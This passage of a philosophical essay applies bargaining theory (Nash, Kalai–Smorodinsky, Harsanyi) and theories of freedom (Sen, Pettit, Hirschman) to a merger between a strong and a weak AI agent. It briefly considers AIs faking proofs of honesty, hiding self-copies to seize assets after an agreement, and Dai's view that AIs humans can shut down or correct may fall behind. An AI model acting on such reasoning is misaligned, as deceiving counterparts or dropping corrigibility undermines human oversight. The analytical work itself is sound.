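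It is zero at x = 0.9 and x = 10.9, where one party gains nothing, and peaks halfway between them. At the peak, Weak gets 5.9 units and Strong gets 94.1, so each gains 5.

Rescaling doesn't change this result. Multiplying Weak's utility function by 1,000 makes the product 1,000 times larger at every x and leaves the peak where it was. The parties need to agree on a disagreement point, but not on how to compare their utilities.

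Nash also showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, it must not depend on the scales used to measure each party's utility, parties in identical positions must get identical results, and removing unchosen options must not change the outcome. None of these conditions involves strength, which affects the outcome only through the disagreement point. This is why Weak gets half of the 10 units saved even though its chance of victory was 1%.

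Weak's good result comes from the damage that war would do. If a war destroys D units, the Nash solution gives Weak:

0.01 · (100 − D) + D / 2

Weak gets 1 unit at D = 0 and 25.5 units at D = 50. A weak party therefore does better the more destructive its resistance would be, even if its chance of winning stays the same. If it can neither win nor destroy anything, it gets nothing. Whether threats of this kind are a fair basis for a deal is part of the question of consent. Fear of loss also affects the split. If both parties have square-root utilities, the Nash solution gives Weak about 4.1 units instead of 5.9.

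The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces Nash's last condition with the requirement that improving a party's options must never leave it worse off. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The result depends on how that maximum is defined. If only deals that both parties would accept count, Strong could get at most 99.1 units and Weak at most 10.9. Each could gain up to 10 units, so each gains 5, and Weak again ends with 5.9.

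If every division counts, the most each party could get is all 100 units, a gain over war of 10.9 for Strong and 99.1 for Weak. Giving each party the same fraction of its maximum gain leaves Weak with about 9.9 units. Strong does slightly better than in war, but Weak gets nine-tenths of the benefit of peace. Armstrong's rule uses the same two maximum gains to scale the utilities, but then adds them up, so Weak gets nothing.

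Strong may want a rule that takes more account of its power. The parties can raise each utility to the power of its weight before multiplying:

(100 − x)^0.99 · x^0.01

This is a power-weighted Nash product whose baseline for both utilities is having no units. Its logarithm is the merged utility function from the logarithmic case, so both peak at x = 1. Linear agents can get the division that Alexander described if their successor multiplies their utilities instead of adding them.

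Measuring from the disagreement point gives the same answer in this example, since 0.9 + 0.01 × 10 is also 1. The two methods agree because the weights match the odds of victory. If Strong cut Weak's weight to 0.005, Weak would refuse the 0.5 units it would get when measuring from zero, but would still accept the 0.95 it would get when measuring from the disagreement point.

| Rule, with linear utilities | Strong's units | Weak's units | Would both accept? |
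|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 89.1 | 0.9 | (disagreement point) |
| Weighted sum, 0.99 and 0.01 | 100 | 0 | No |
| 1% lottery (expected) | 99 | 1 | Yes |
| Power-weighted Nash product | 99 | 1 | Yes |
| Nash solution | 94.1 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, acceptable deals only | 94.1 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, all divisions | 90.1 | 9.9 | Yes |

The acceptance test rules out only the weighted sum. Strong would argue for the power-weighted product and Weak for almost anything else, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Strong can complain that the Nash solution rewards Weak for being able to do harm. Weak can answer that peace requires both of them, so 9.9 of the 10 units saved is too much for one side.

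### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists have argued about lotteries and fairness since soon after Harsanyi's theorem appeared. Diamond (1967) gave the best-known counterexample in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. Bradley and Stefánsson retell it in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with two people, Robbie and Bobbie, who are equally deserving and would benefit equally from a good that only one of them can have. A decision maker can give the good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a fair coin.

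Harsanyi's sum is the same for all three options. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. They have to reject a principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, which says that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. The outcome is equally good whether Robbie or Bobbie gets the good, so by this principle the toss cannot be better than giving it to either one outright.

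Bradley and Stefánsson defend the toss by arguing that a chance can have value of its own. If a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, then two such chances are together worth more than one certainty. They think it is permissible, but not required, to value chances this way.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a weighted utilitarian planner that chooses at random. Its main theorem implies that a planner must either choose at random or violate at least one of a set of ethical requirements. In Diamond's example, the proposed planner does what he wanted.

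Diamond's objection gives Weak limited help because his decision maker cares about fairness and Strong has no reason to. A linear Weak also values a chance only for what it can expect to win. Dai's AIs want a lottery because each does better with it than with war. This self-interest is the stronger basis for a merger between agents that share no values, but it supports only as large a chance as Weak can bargain for.

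Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, questions Harsanyi's conditions in a different way. Economists can define a person's utility from their choices among lotteries or from how strongly they prefer one change to another. Harsanyi's theorem uses the first definition, and a later theorem by Harvey reaches a similar sum of utilities using the second. Hosoya proves that if both theorems hold, under some further assumptions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for everyone. No single condition seems to require this, so Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's conditions is much stronger than it looks.

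### The case for geometric averaging

A power-weighted Nash product is a geometric average, which multiplies numbers where an ordinary average adds them. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for averaging utilities this way, starting from two familiar ideals. In both, you imagine that you don't know which person you are. A utilitarian then maximises everyone's average expected utility, and an egalitarian maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off.

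Both ideals depend on arbitrary scales, and each lets one extreme character dominate the outcome. Garrabrant imagines Cookie Monster, who gets a "bazillion" utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian would give him nearly all the resources. He also imagines Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and is always the worst off. An egalitarian would have everyone else work on Oscar's behalf, even though nothing they do raises his utility by much.

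Garrabrant says that combining people's utilities requires knowing the probability of being each person, and the zero point and scale of each person's utility. He thinks there is some hope of settling the probabilities and zero points, but says he has no direct way to find the scales. He proves that, once the probabilities and zero points are fixed, some choice of scales makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same action. That action maximises the geometric average of people's utilities, and with equal probabilities it is the Nash solution. The proof assumes that people can use lotteries and that some action gives everyone more than zero utility.

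In the running example, we can set the zero points at 89.1 and 0.9 and divide each party's gain by 5. Both parties then score exactly 1 at the Nash division. The egalitarian picks that division because any other leaves one party below 1. The utilitarian is indifferent because the two scores add up to 2 at every division. With linear utilities, then, only the egalitarian half of the argument determines which division is chosen.

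If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the zero point is having nothing, the same method gives Strong 99 units and Weak 1. But it is not obvious why the probability of being Weak should equal Weak's chance of winning a war. Garrabrant means the probabilities to reflect the extent to which different people exist, not how powerful they are. His argument supports multiplying the utilities but not using military strength as the exponent, which is what Strong wants.

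Commenting on Garrabrant's post, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines a world in which 99.99% of agents are paperclip makers without feelings. He thinks others may have reason to make some paperclips for them if every agent has equal bargaining power, but not if the paperclip makers are all locked in a box. The Nash solution gives the same result when the disagreement point is what each side could secure alone, since agents in a box can neither win nor destroy anything. A weak party that hopes for more than it could get through threats has to appeal to a moral principle that the strong party already accepts.

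Multiplying also has some mathematical support. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours more. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They compare two ways to combine several agents into one. Linear pooling averages the agents' probabilities, which amounts to picking one agent at random and letting it decide alone. Logarithmic pooling raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, then multiplies the results.

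Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent at once, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

For example, suppose agent 1 assigns probabilities of 30%, 0.1% and 69.9% to outcomes A, B and C, and agent 2 assigns the same probabilities with A and B swapped. Each agent has a welfare of about −0.62 when it acts alone. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling raises the probability of C to about 95%, and each agent's welfare rises to −0.53. Linear pooling leaves C at 69.9% but raises the probability of each agent's least preferred outcome from 0.1% to about 15%, so each agent's welfare falls to −1.47.

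In this example both agents gain because C is a compromise that each already likes. With only two outcomes, there would be no such compromise. Lee and colleagues also construct groups of agents that no set of positive weights can satisfy. Their test compares the pool with what each agent would do by itself, not with a war that the agent would probably lose, so a weak party could have good reason to join a pool that fails the test.

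### Breaking the independence axiom

Critics of these rules point out that they conflict with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. As Hosoya states it, if lottery P is better than lottery Q, then a mixture of P with a third lottery R is better than a mixture of Q with R in the same proportions. Suppose that Dai's merged AI ranks paperclips above staples. Mixing each half-and-half with paperclips turns the first into paperclips for certain and the second into a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples. By independence, the certain paperclips are better, so an AI that prefers the toss to both of its outcomes violates the axiom.

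One could try to keep the axiom by multiplying what the parties actually receive instead of what they expect. Suppose the successor can keep a guaranteed division of 99 units for Strong and 1 for Weak, or toss a coin that gives Strong 200 units on heads and Weak 4 units on tails, with nothing for the other party. Two linear parties would both prefer the coin toss, since it gives Strong an expected 100 units and Weak an expected 2. But one party ends with nothing however the coin lands, so the product is always zero and the successor declines the toss.

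That breaks Harsanyi's third condition, under which an option that is better for everyone must be better overall. Multiplying the expected amounts avoids this problem but violates independence. By Harsanyi's theorem, a successor that satisfies both conditions maximises a weighted sum, which a linear Weak had reason to refuse.

Defenders of expected utility can fairly reply that Nash bargaining is a procedure, not a set of preferences. People can use it to settle on an outcome, then build an ordinary maximiser to carry it out. If the Pareto front is curved at the chosen point, some weighted sum has its maximum at that point. If the front is flat, the parties can draw lots over which maximiser to build. On this view, the merged agent never needs strange preferences.

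The reply works well for a single decision that both parties can foresee. It works less well for a successor that will act for a very long time, because weights that give Weak a good outcome on one set of options can give it nothing on the next. To avoid that, the parties would have to specify in advance what happens in every situation, or build the procedure into the successor, which would then no longer be an expected utility maximiser in the usual sense.

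### The second draw

Bradley and Stefánsson, citing the economist Mark Machina, discuss a puzzle for a rule that prefers lotteries. If tossing a coin is better than giving the good to Bobbie, it should still be better after the coin has landed in Bobbie's favour. So the decision maker should toss again, and then again. If each toss uses up some resources, they will gradually run out.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the decision maker tosses again when the first toss favours Bobbie, Robbie's overall chance is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and Bobbie's is 1/4. Someone who wanted equal chances therefore has reason to stop after one toss. They consider this compatible with a different answer, that the good belongs to Bobbie once the coin has landed in Bobbie's favour.

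They make a similar point about a decision maker who tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets a good. Whoever wins it will bear a small loss, although a third person could have had it without any loss. After the toss, giving the good to anyone but the third person looks wasteful. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the chance itself was valuable to each of the two, and that going back on the plan would take that value away. A decision maker who cares about chances can foresee this and will keep to the plan.

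If Weak could demand one new draw after losing, its chance of winning would rise from 1% to 1.99%. If Strong could do so, Weak's chance would fall to 0.01%. Bradley and Stefánsson show why a successor that values the agreed chances would refuse both requests, but not how Weak could be sure of getting such a successor. Holding the draw before building the successor avoids this problem, because an AI that wants only paperclips wouldn't want to draw again.

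### When a weighted sum is good enough

A sum of utilities can sometimes be acceptable even when the utilities are linear. Two equally strong linear agents can agree to give each resource to whichever can use it better, and each may then expect more than half the value it could have produced with all the resources. Agents of unequal strength can make a similar agreement if the resources differ.

Suppose each of the 100 units is worth one point to Strong, while their values to Weak are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points. A war destroys units at random, so the expected scores are still 89.1 and 0.9. The parties agree that Weak will get the units worth more than 1.9 points to it. Weak receives 5 units with an average value of 1.95, for a total of 9.75 points, and Strong keeps 95. Both do better than in war. A successor that maximises a weighted sum will make this division if the weights are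 about 0.655 for Strong and 0.345 for Weak.

Those weights are far from 99 to 1 because the parties chose the division first and then looked for weights to match. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, Weak would get a unit only if it were worth more than 99 points to Weak, so Weak would get none.

The arrangement is sensitive to small errors in Weak's scores, though. If every unit turns out to be worth 5% less to Weak than the parties believed, none is worth more than 1.9 points and Weak gets nothing. If every unit is worth 5% more, Weak gets about 9.5 units. A successor that maximised the Nash product would choose the same division in both cases, because multiplying all of Weak's scores by the same number does not change which division has the highest product.

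## What does the weak party lose if its goals are still served?

Suppose Weak negotiates well. Both parties hand over everything they have to create a successor, then shut down. The successor spends 5.9 units on Weak's purposes, as under the Nash solution, whereas war would have given Weak an expected 0.9. By the provisional definition this is still assimilation, because no one remains who can speak or decide for Weak. Someone who sees no harm in such a merger could answer that the definition is wrong.

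### The case that nothing is lost

This answer rests on two premises. First, a party matters only through its utility function, so if two outcomes score the same by that function, the difference between them doesn't matter to the party. Second, the merged agent promotes that function to the extent agreed. If both are true, Weak has no reason to regret disappearing, as long as its goals do at least as well as they would have otherwise.

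The argument is convincing for a paperclip maximiser. Suppose it can turn one unit of resource into 100 paperclips, while the successor has better factories and can make 110. The maximiser scores one point per paperclip and nothing extra for making them itself, so it would choose to hand over the unit and shut down. It would also give the successor any good wire in its own circuits.

A paperclip maximiser's only reason to survive is to make sure that someone makes the paperclips, but that can still be a strong reason. If its successor would make 110 paperclips for every 100 it would make itself, but might fail and make none, the maximiser should agree to be replaced only if the successor's chance of success is above 100/110, or about 91%.

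Economists often reason about people in a similar way. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) describes how they value a shopper's budget set, which is every bundle of goods the shopper can afford. In the standard theory, the whole set is worth only as much as the bundle the shopper picks, so economists would count the shopper as just as well off if every other bundle became unavailable. A merger similarly removes every option except the one Weak negotiated.

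Sen replies that economists can confuse how much freedom the shopper has with whether that freedom matters to the shopper's interests. Someone can argue that the lost options were worth nothing, but the shopper still has fewer options.

### Well-being and agency

In his Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Agency is forming goals and acting on them, including goals that bring the person no benefit. A nurse who volunteers in an epidemic may damage her own well-being and still succeed as an agent.

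A utility function can include unselfish goals, so the nurse alone doesn't refute the first premise. Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* gives a harder case. Natasha would choose to go out this evening, but authoritarian guardians order her to. Sen thinks the order violates her freedom even though she does exactly what she would have done anyway. A utility function that scores only where Natasha spends the evening gives the same number whether she chooses to go out or is ordered to.

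But Sen thinks that people can be free even when they don't choose for themselves. The philosopher Philip Pettit recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). The doctors know that the patient would refuse a treatment, so they withhold it even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. Sen counts this as respecting the patient's liberty. He says the same of police who prevent street crime, because people who don't want to be mugged get what they want without directing the police.

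These examples help the defender of mergers. Weak is like the patient, and the successor is like doctors who faithfully carry out the patient's wishes. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life in which people must actively achieve everything for themselves. If Pettit's defence of Sen is right, Weak loses nothing important merely by letting someone else do the work.

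Pettit adds, though, that a person's preference must be decisive, meaning that they get A if they prefer A and would get B if they preferred B. If it were enough for the preference to be satisfied, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected.

Weak meets this condition on the day of the merger. If it had wanted staples instead of paperclips, the parties would have written staples into the merged utility function. Weak stops meeting the condition the next day, because it has no preferences left that could change. Pettit allows that others can act on someone's past instructions, and that people can control an arrangement without acting if they would step in once it stopped suiting them. A patient who left instructions may wake up and give new ones, but after a full merger nobody is left to change the instructions or step in.

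A paperclip maximiser would not mind losing its agency if its goal were still served. It expects never to prefer staples, and it would regard a future self that did as a malfunction. So the dispute is about whether agency is worth something to a party that does not value it. Sen and Pettit write about people, who usually do value it. It is much harder to say who loses anything when a paperclip maximiser gets more paperclips and willingly shuts down.

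### The kind master

Weak might instead survive in some form, but under the successor's control. Pettit's second condition applies here, that a person's preferences must not depend on someone else's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to give his poor subjects food, teachers and medical care. They flourish and may decline any of it, but they have these choices only as long as he feels generous. If they could keep his gifts coming by flattering him and his favourites, Pettit thinks they would give up their status as persons in doing so.

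The example fits the account of freedom that Pettit had set out in the 1990s, which equates freedom with the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, with little difficulty or danger, even if it never does. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit starts from Berlin's image of a free choice as a set of open doors. He adds that a doorkeeper who could close any of them is in charge even if every door stays open. The same holds for a husband who has legal powers his wife lacks, or an employer who can fire workers at will. The idea goes back to the Romans, who, as Pettit writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), thought slaves unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

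Domination comes in degrees, so Weak can have some freedom in this sense even though Strong would win 99% of wars between them. Suppose the two divide the territory, with 99 units for Strong and 1 for Weak. Attacking would leave Strong with an expected 89.1 units, so it would give up 9.9 units for the chance to take one. That expected loss gives Weak some protection even against an unfriendly Strong. If Weak instead lives in a small domain inside the successor's territory, and the successor can reclaim the domain without a fight, Weak loses this protection and may be more dominated than before, even if it is richer.

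Domination is usually power over other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a Weak that has shut down can't be dominated. If domination were the only thing wrong with a merger, Weak could solve the problem by dissolving completely. Sen's point about agency better explains why that would be an odd kind of freedom.

The successor also can't withdraw its help on a whim, as the oil-rich ruler can, because Weak's goals are part of its own utility function. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) considers a similar question about an AI that is far more intelligent than humans and reliably friendly to them. On Pettit's later definition, interference is arbitrary if the person it affects does not control it. Good motives do not change that, and it is not obvious that permanently good motives would.

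Luck then points out that the same reasoning applies to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would want such a God to exist has to reject some step in the argument that we should not want a friendly superintelligence. The comparison gives these people a reason to think that domination can be worth accepting, but it doesn't show that domination leaves their freedom intact.

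Pettit thinks it may be better for the subjects to flatter the ruler than to starve, although he finds the same bargain unjustifiable in normal circumstances. Weak faces a 99% chance of losing everything in a war, so it could accept Pettit's whole account and still sign. Pettit also reports that Niko Kolodny has challenged the role republicans give domination in deciding what the law and the state ought to do.

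### A snapshot of Weak's values

The second premise was that the successor promotes Weak's utility function. But the successor has only a record of that function from the day of the merger, and the record could be wrong.

Suppose the record defines a paperclip as a piece of wire bent into a certain shape. Weak would have rejected any clip too flimsy to hold paper, but nobody wrote this down because nobody had ever made such a clip. The successor finds it can make ten times as many clips from extremely thin wire. This is a great success by the record's definition, but before the merger, Weak would have looked at the first batch and stopped the machines.

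Unlike a person, an AI has code that it could copy exactly and hand over to reduce this risk. If the code already makes the AI reject flimsy clips, the successor will reject them too. A copy helps less when the code does not determine how to treat something new, because the original AI might have decided by learning more or asking its makers.

Even a perfect record can go out of date. If a community replaced a tenth of its aims each decade, it would still hold about 48% of its original aims after seven decades and about 10% after 22. If a successor had recorded the original aims and spent one unit of resources on them at that point, only about a tenth would go to anything the community would still have wanted.

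An unchangeable record would suit a paperclip maximiser, since a version of itself with new aims would make fewer paperclips. But people tend to regard some changes in their aims as growth and others as corruption. In a critique of Sen, Ananta Kumar Giri argues that Sen's separation of agency from well-being is unhelpful, and that his account neglects how people develop, organise and criticise themselves. If Giri is right, a person's present goals are only part of what a merger should preserve, because the person would have gone on revising them.

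The successor might try to update the record by working out what Weak would have come to want. Pettit assumes that the choices someone would have made can give that person power only if they express something about how the person actually is. The unconscious patient still has wishes that such choices can express. After Weak shuts down, only the successor's model of Weak has Weak's wishes. If the model can learn, form new aims and object to the successor's mistakes, it is hard to say how it differs from Weak, and the parties have in effect kept Weak running. A cruder model could misjudge Weak's wishes, and again nobody would be left to notice.

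### What self-rule costs at a 1% weight

A defender of the first premise has a good reply to much of this. If Weak cares about making its own decisions, that is one of its goals and belongs in its utility function. Sen argues similarly about ethics in *Freedom of Choice*, where he says that an evaluation of consequences can include the value of people's freedoms and the badness of violating them. Natasha's utility function could likewise score going out by choice higher than going out under orders.

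The reply preserves the premise but changes the merger. The successor can satisfy this part of the utility function only if Weak continues to exist and make its own decisions. The successor must also be willing to make the sacrifices that Weak's independence requires.

Suppose again that both parties score one point for each unit that goes to their purposes. Weak also scores v points for running a domain of its own, whatever the domain's size. The domain takes d units that Strong could have used. At weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the successor grants it only if:

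0.01 · (d + v) > 0.99 · d

This simplifies to v > 98d. If self-rule is worth 5 points to Weak, the largest domain it can get is about 0.051 units. That is more than in the earlier cases, where a weighted sum gave the linear Weak nothing. But if Weak needs at least 0.1 units to run anything, it gets no domain.

Independence may also be dangerous to Strong. Suppose Weak needs only 0.01 units, but there is a 1% chance that it will use its independence to start a fight that destroys 10 of the units devoted to Strong's purposes. The expected damage is 0.1 units, ten times the size of the domain. Self-rule must then be worth more than 10.88 points to Weak, up from 0.98 without the risk. Strong's fear of what Weak might do could therefore matter far more than the resources Weak uses.

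Strong gives up the least by allowing self-rule where it has no use for the place and no reason to fear its inhabitants, as on a barren asteroid with too few resources to support weapons. The successor will allow self-rule there if it gives any positive weight to the weak party's values.

Even then, Weak's position may not be secure. Suppose Weak values self-rule at 5 points and has a domain of 0.05 units. If a new use later makes that land twice as valuable for Strong's purposes, the successor will take it back. The successor is like Pettit's doorkeeper, except that it follows a formula. Weak could write its utility function to reward only self-rule that the successor cannot revoke. The successor would then have to give up the right to reclaim the land, which is a bigger sacrifice for Strong than a temporary grant.

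Weak would also have an incentive to exaggerate how much it values self-rule, so it is probably safer to agree on a domain first and then fit the weights to it, as with the division of resources.

Giving every party a domain also creates a logical difficulty. Sen's 1970 "liberal paradox", which Pettit summarises, concerns rules that turn individual preferences into a collective ranking. Sen proved that no such rule can always produce a consistent ranking if it must work for any set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide some matter in their own personal sphere.

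Suppose a smoky factory could stand on Strong's land, on Weak's land, or nowhere. Strong would rather have no factory, but if there must be one, Strong wants it on its own land, where it can watch it. Weak wants the factory's products but would rather have the smoke next door. Their rankings are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nowhere | Strong's land | Weak's land |
| Weak | Strong's land | Weak's land | Nowhere |

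If each party decides about its own land, having no factory ranks above having one on Strong's land, and having one on Weak's land ranks above having none. But both parties would rather have the factory on Strong's land than on Weak's, so the ranking is circular.

A successor that maximises a weighted sum always follows unanimous preferences, so it will never put the factory on Weak's land. With weights of 99 to 1, it will probably build no factory, and Weak's right to decide about its own land will have no effect. The parties could avoid this if each cared enough about the other's right to decide, but a values handshake doesn't require them to.

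### Friends and families

People often take on each other's aims while remaining separate people. A parent may care about a child's happiness almost as much as their own, and friends put effort into projects they care about only because the other does.

Suppose a sister has 100 units and her brother has none. Both have logarithmic utility, and she counts his utility at 1% of her own. She does best by giving him about 0.99 units, almost exactly what Weak got when logarithmic agents merged at weights of 99 to 1. But the brother still exists, and he can spend the money on something she would never have thought of. If she misunderstands what he needs, he can tell her. Because she cares about him and not a list of his aims, she can start caring about his painting if he gives up chess for it.

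This partial merging avoids the snapshot problem, but it can leave the brother dominated. If he has no other income, he depends on his sister's goodwill, just as the oil-rich ruler's subjects depend on the ruler's. Her affection does not remove the problem, as Pettit's example of the indulgent husband shows. The brother is less vulnerable if he has work of his own or the legal standing to hold her to a promise. People also usually belong to several groups, such as a family, a workplace and a circle of friends, so they don't have to rely on any one group for everything they care about.

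### Agents made of agents

A family, company or state can act as a single agent while its members also act for themselves. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude, that there is no good mathematical theory of such cases. He calls the whole a superagent and its members subagents, and he focuses on systems where beliefs and goals help explain the behaviour of both. For example, a company may have a strategy while its employees have their own plans. The company may also have goals about its employees, such as making them more loyal.

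Kulveit wants a theory that describes wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The pooling rules that Lee and colleagues studied do better, since they combine several probability distributions into another distribution. But Lee and colleagues compare how well each agent fares inside and outside the pool, and don't examine whether it can still act once it has joined.

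Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where a superagent gains agency at the expense of its subagents. He sees a similar range in how people treat their own motivations. Some run what he calls an "internal dictatorship" and suppress many of them, while he tries to get his different desires to cooperate and trust the whole. Most of all, he wants a theory that can express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. In these terms, a full merger of Strong and Weak creates a superagent with no subagents to be kind to.

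He does not offer such a theory, but a reviewer of the post sketched a small model of when a group counts as an agent. In it, a decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails, or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player can count as an agent, because tossing is the best choice for someone who thinks the opponent will anticipate and exploit any definite choice. But the pair can't count as an agent, because their joint result is an even mixture of four definite results. The pair as a whole can't prefer that mixture to all four, just as Dai's merged AI couldn't prefer a lottery.

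If both players choose heads, a utility function that rewards only that result makes heads the best choice for the pair, and for each player given what the other does. A whole and its parts can then all be agents at once. But the same would be true in the model if one player chose heads freely and the other did so under threat, so the model cannot yet represent the kindness Kulveit is looking for.

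## Does it matter that the weak party cannot leave or renegotiate?

Someone who joins a group freely and someone who joins under threat may behave the same way for years. They tend to differ once they become unhappy with the group, because the free member can complain or leave without much danger. After a full merger, Weak can do neither, even if it joined freely.

The economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which grew out of his study of Nigeria's struggling railways. Customers who change shops and citizens who emigrate use exit, while those who stay and complain use voice.

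Customers who leave put strong pressure on managers, who learn that something is wrong but often don't learn what. Managers learn more from complaints, but complaining takes time, can bring reprisals, and may achieve little unless many people do it together. A credible threat to leave makes managers take complaints more seriously. But when the most dissatisfied people leave, they stop complaining, and things may get worse for those who stay.

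After a merger of the kind Dai proposed, Weak cannot leave, because it has handed over everything it could leave with. It also cannot push for different terms, because it has either shut down or rewritten itself to share the successor's goals.

A short guide to Hirschman's book, Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, treats the loss of both exit and voice as a sign of oppression. The guide is about people, and it would be odd to call a paperclip maximiser oppressed because it shut down according to its own plan. Even so, the maximiser has lost some leverage, because neither party can threaten war after a merger. If the parties had instead divided the territory 99 to 1 and either could still leave the agreement and fight, Strong would lose 9.9 units on average in a war and Weak only 0.1, so Strong would have a good reason to listen to Weak's complaints.

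A party that insists on keeping its voice may be unable to merge at all. Dai has pointed out that an AI designed so that humans can shut it down or change how it works probably can't merge with an AI that lacks this feature. He expects the ability to merge to be an important competitive advantage, so humans who kept a say over their AI could fall behind those who didn't.

### Islands and the sea

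The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes exit central to his account of a free society. His book *The Liberal Archipelago*, which Norton (2021) reviews in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, compares society to a sea and the associations people form to islands. Each association sets its own rules and can enforce them on its members. Those who refuse to comply leave, or the others exclude them. Many of the associations may be illiberal, but the society as a whole is liberal because it respects people's freedom to form associations and move between them.

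Norton notes that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs freely. The theory therefore fits Weak better than theories based on the value of self-rule for its own sake, since a party such as a paperclip maximiser may not care about freedom but still has a use for an island where it can make paperclips.

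If a whole society of AIs merged, as Dai thought it might, a dissatisfied Weak would have nowhere to go. Even if some agents stayed outside, Weak would need one of them to take it in. Kukathas's theory also requires somewhere to go, since leaving an illiberal group is much easier when there is a liberal society outside it.

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to arguments like his that a formal right to leave is worth little to those least able to use it. A group's leader and its poorest member may have the same legal right to leave, but the leader has savings and contacts outside, while the poorest member might have neither. The group may also treat its poorest member worst, which would give that member the most reason to leave.

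Weak could easily end up in that position. Suppose its agreement with Strong lets it leave at any time, but Weak disarmed when it joined. Its chance of winning a war is now 0.01%, and it can no longer destroy anything by fighting. If leaving means contesting all 100 units again, Weak can expect to get 0.01 units if it leaves. Strong could then cut Weak's share from 1 unit to 0.02, and Weak would still be better off staying. An agreement that let Weak take its original unit when it left would be worth more to Weak, but only if something stopped Strong from seizing that unit afterwards.

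The right to leave can also harm a weak party made up of many people. The members with the best prospects elsewhere tend to go first, and they may be the ones who would have led protests. Hirschman noted that autocrats sometimes allow or order their critics to emigrate for this reason, as Fidel Castro did in Cuba. If Strong absorbed a small nation and opened the borders, the emigrants might do well while the nation lost its ability to speak for itself.

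Emigration doesn't always have this effect. In the fifty years before the First World War, many European states gave more people the vote while large numbers of their citizens were leaving. Hirschman argued that the departures relieved enough pressure for rulers to feel safe allowing some voice. It is hard to say which pattern would hold for an absorbed nation. The second pattern seems to require rulers who fear the people who remain, and at odds of 99 to 1 Strong might have little to fear.

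### The country that accepted compensation

A right to reopen an agreement is dangerous for Weak if Strong has it too. In Dai's example, countries A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A can still go to war after a losing roll, B's chance of being taken over rises from 90% to 99%. A lottery between Strong and Weak has the same weakness.

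B might instead agree to be taken over with certainty if it is compensated for the 10% chance it is giving up. Dai pointed out that A could then take everything B owns, including the compensation. A right to complain wouldn't help B then, and a right to secede would help only if B had kept the means to defend itself.

An irrevocable merger could solve this problem because Strong cannot leave either, which is the merger's main attraction for Weak. If both parties hand over their assets to a successor and shut down, Strong no longer exists to take back Weak's compensation. The successor spends resources on Weak's purposes because those purposes are part of its own utility function.

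This protection depends on how the parties hand over their assets. If Weak transfers its assets first, it is in B's position. To avoid that, the parties could build the successor at a site they both monitor, then move their assets to it gradually, in steps designed so that any attempt to cheat would help the other side. They would also need to check that the successor really had the agreed utility function, but an AI capable of proving its honesty might also be able to fake the proof.

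Software can also copy itself. Before the handover, Strong could hide a copy that still had its old goals, and the copy could try to seize the assets once Weak had shut down. Weak could hide a copy too, but it would probably have fewer hidden resources to fight with. Governments find it easier to punish people who break agreements, partly because people have bodies and can't be in several places at once.

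Weak can calculate how confident it must be that the merger will hold. Suppose its values are linear, as before, and that it gets one unit if the merger binds Strong and nothing if it doesn't. War would give it an expected 0.9 units, so it should merge only if it is at least 90% confident. If it had negotiated the 5.9 units of the Nash solution, about 15% confidence would be enough. But Weak should be suspicious of generous terms, since a Strong that planned to cheat would lose nothing by promising more.

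### A fixed share or a right to renegotiate

If the merger does bind both parties and guarantees Weak one unit forever, whether Weak should want that guarantee depends on how its strength would have changed without the merger. The natural comparison is a treaty in which the two parties stay separate, renegotiate from time to time, and give Weak a share equal to its current chance of winning a war.

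If Weak's strength would have fallen from 1% to 0.01%, renegotiation would have left it with 0.01 units, a hundredth of the 1 unit it gets from the fixed share. If its strength would have grown to 10%, renegotiation would have brought it 10 units, so the fixed share leaves it with 9 fewer.

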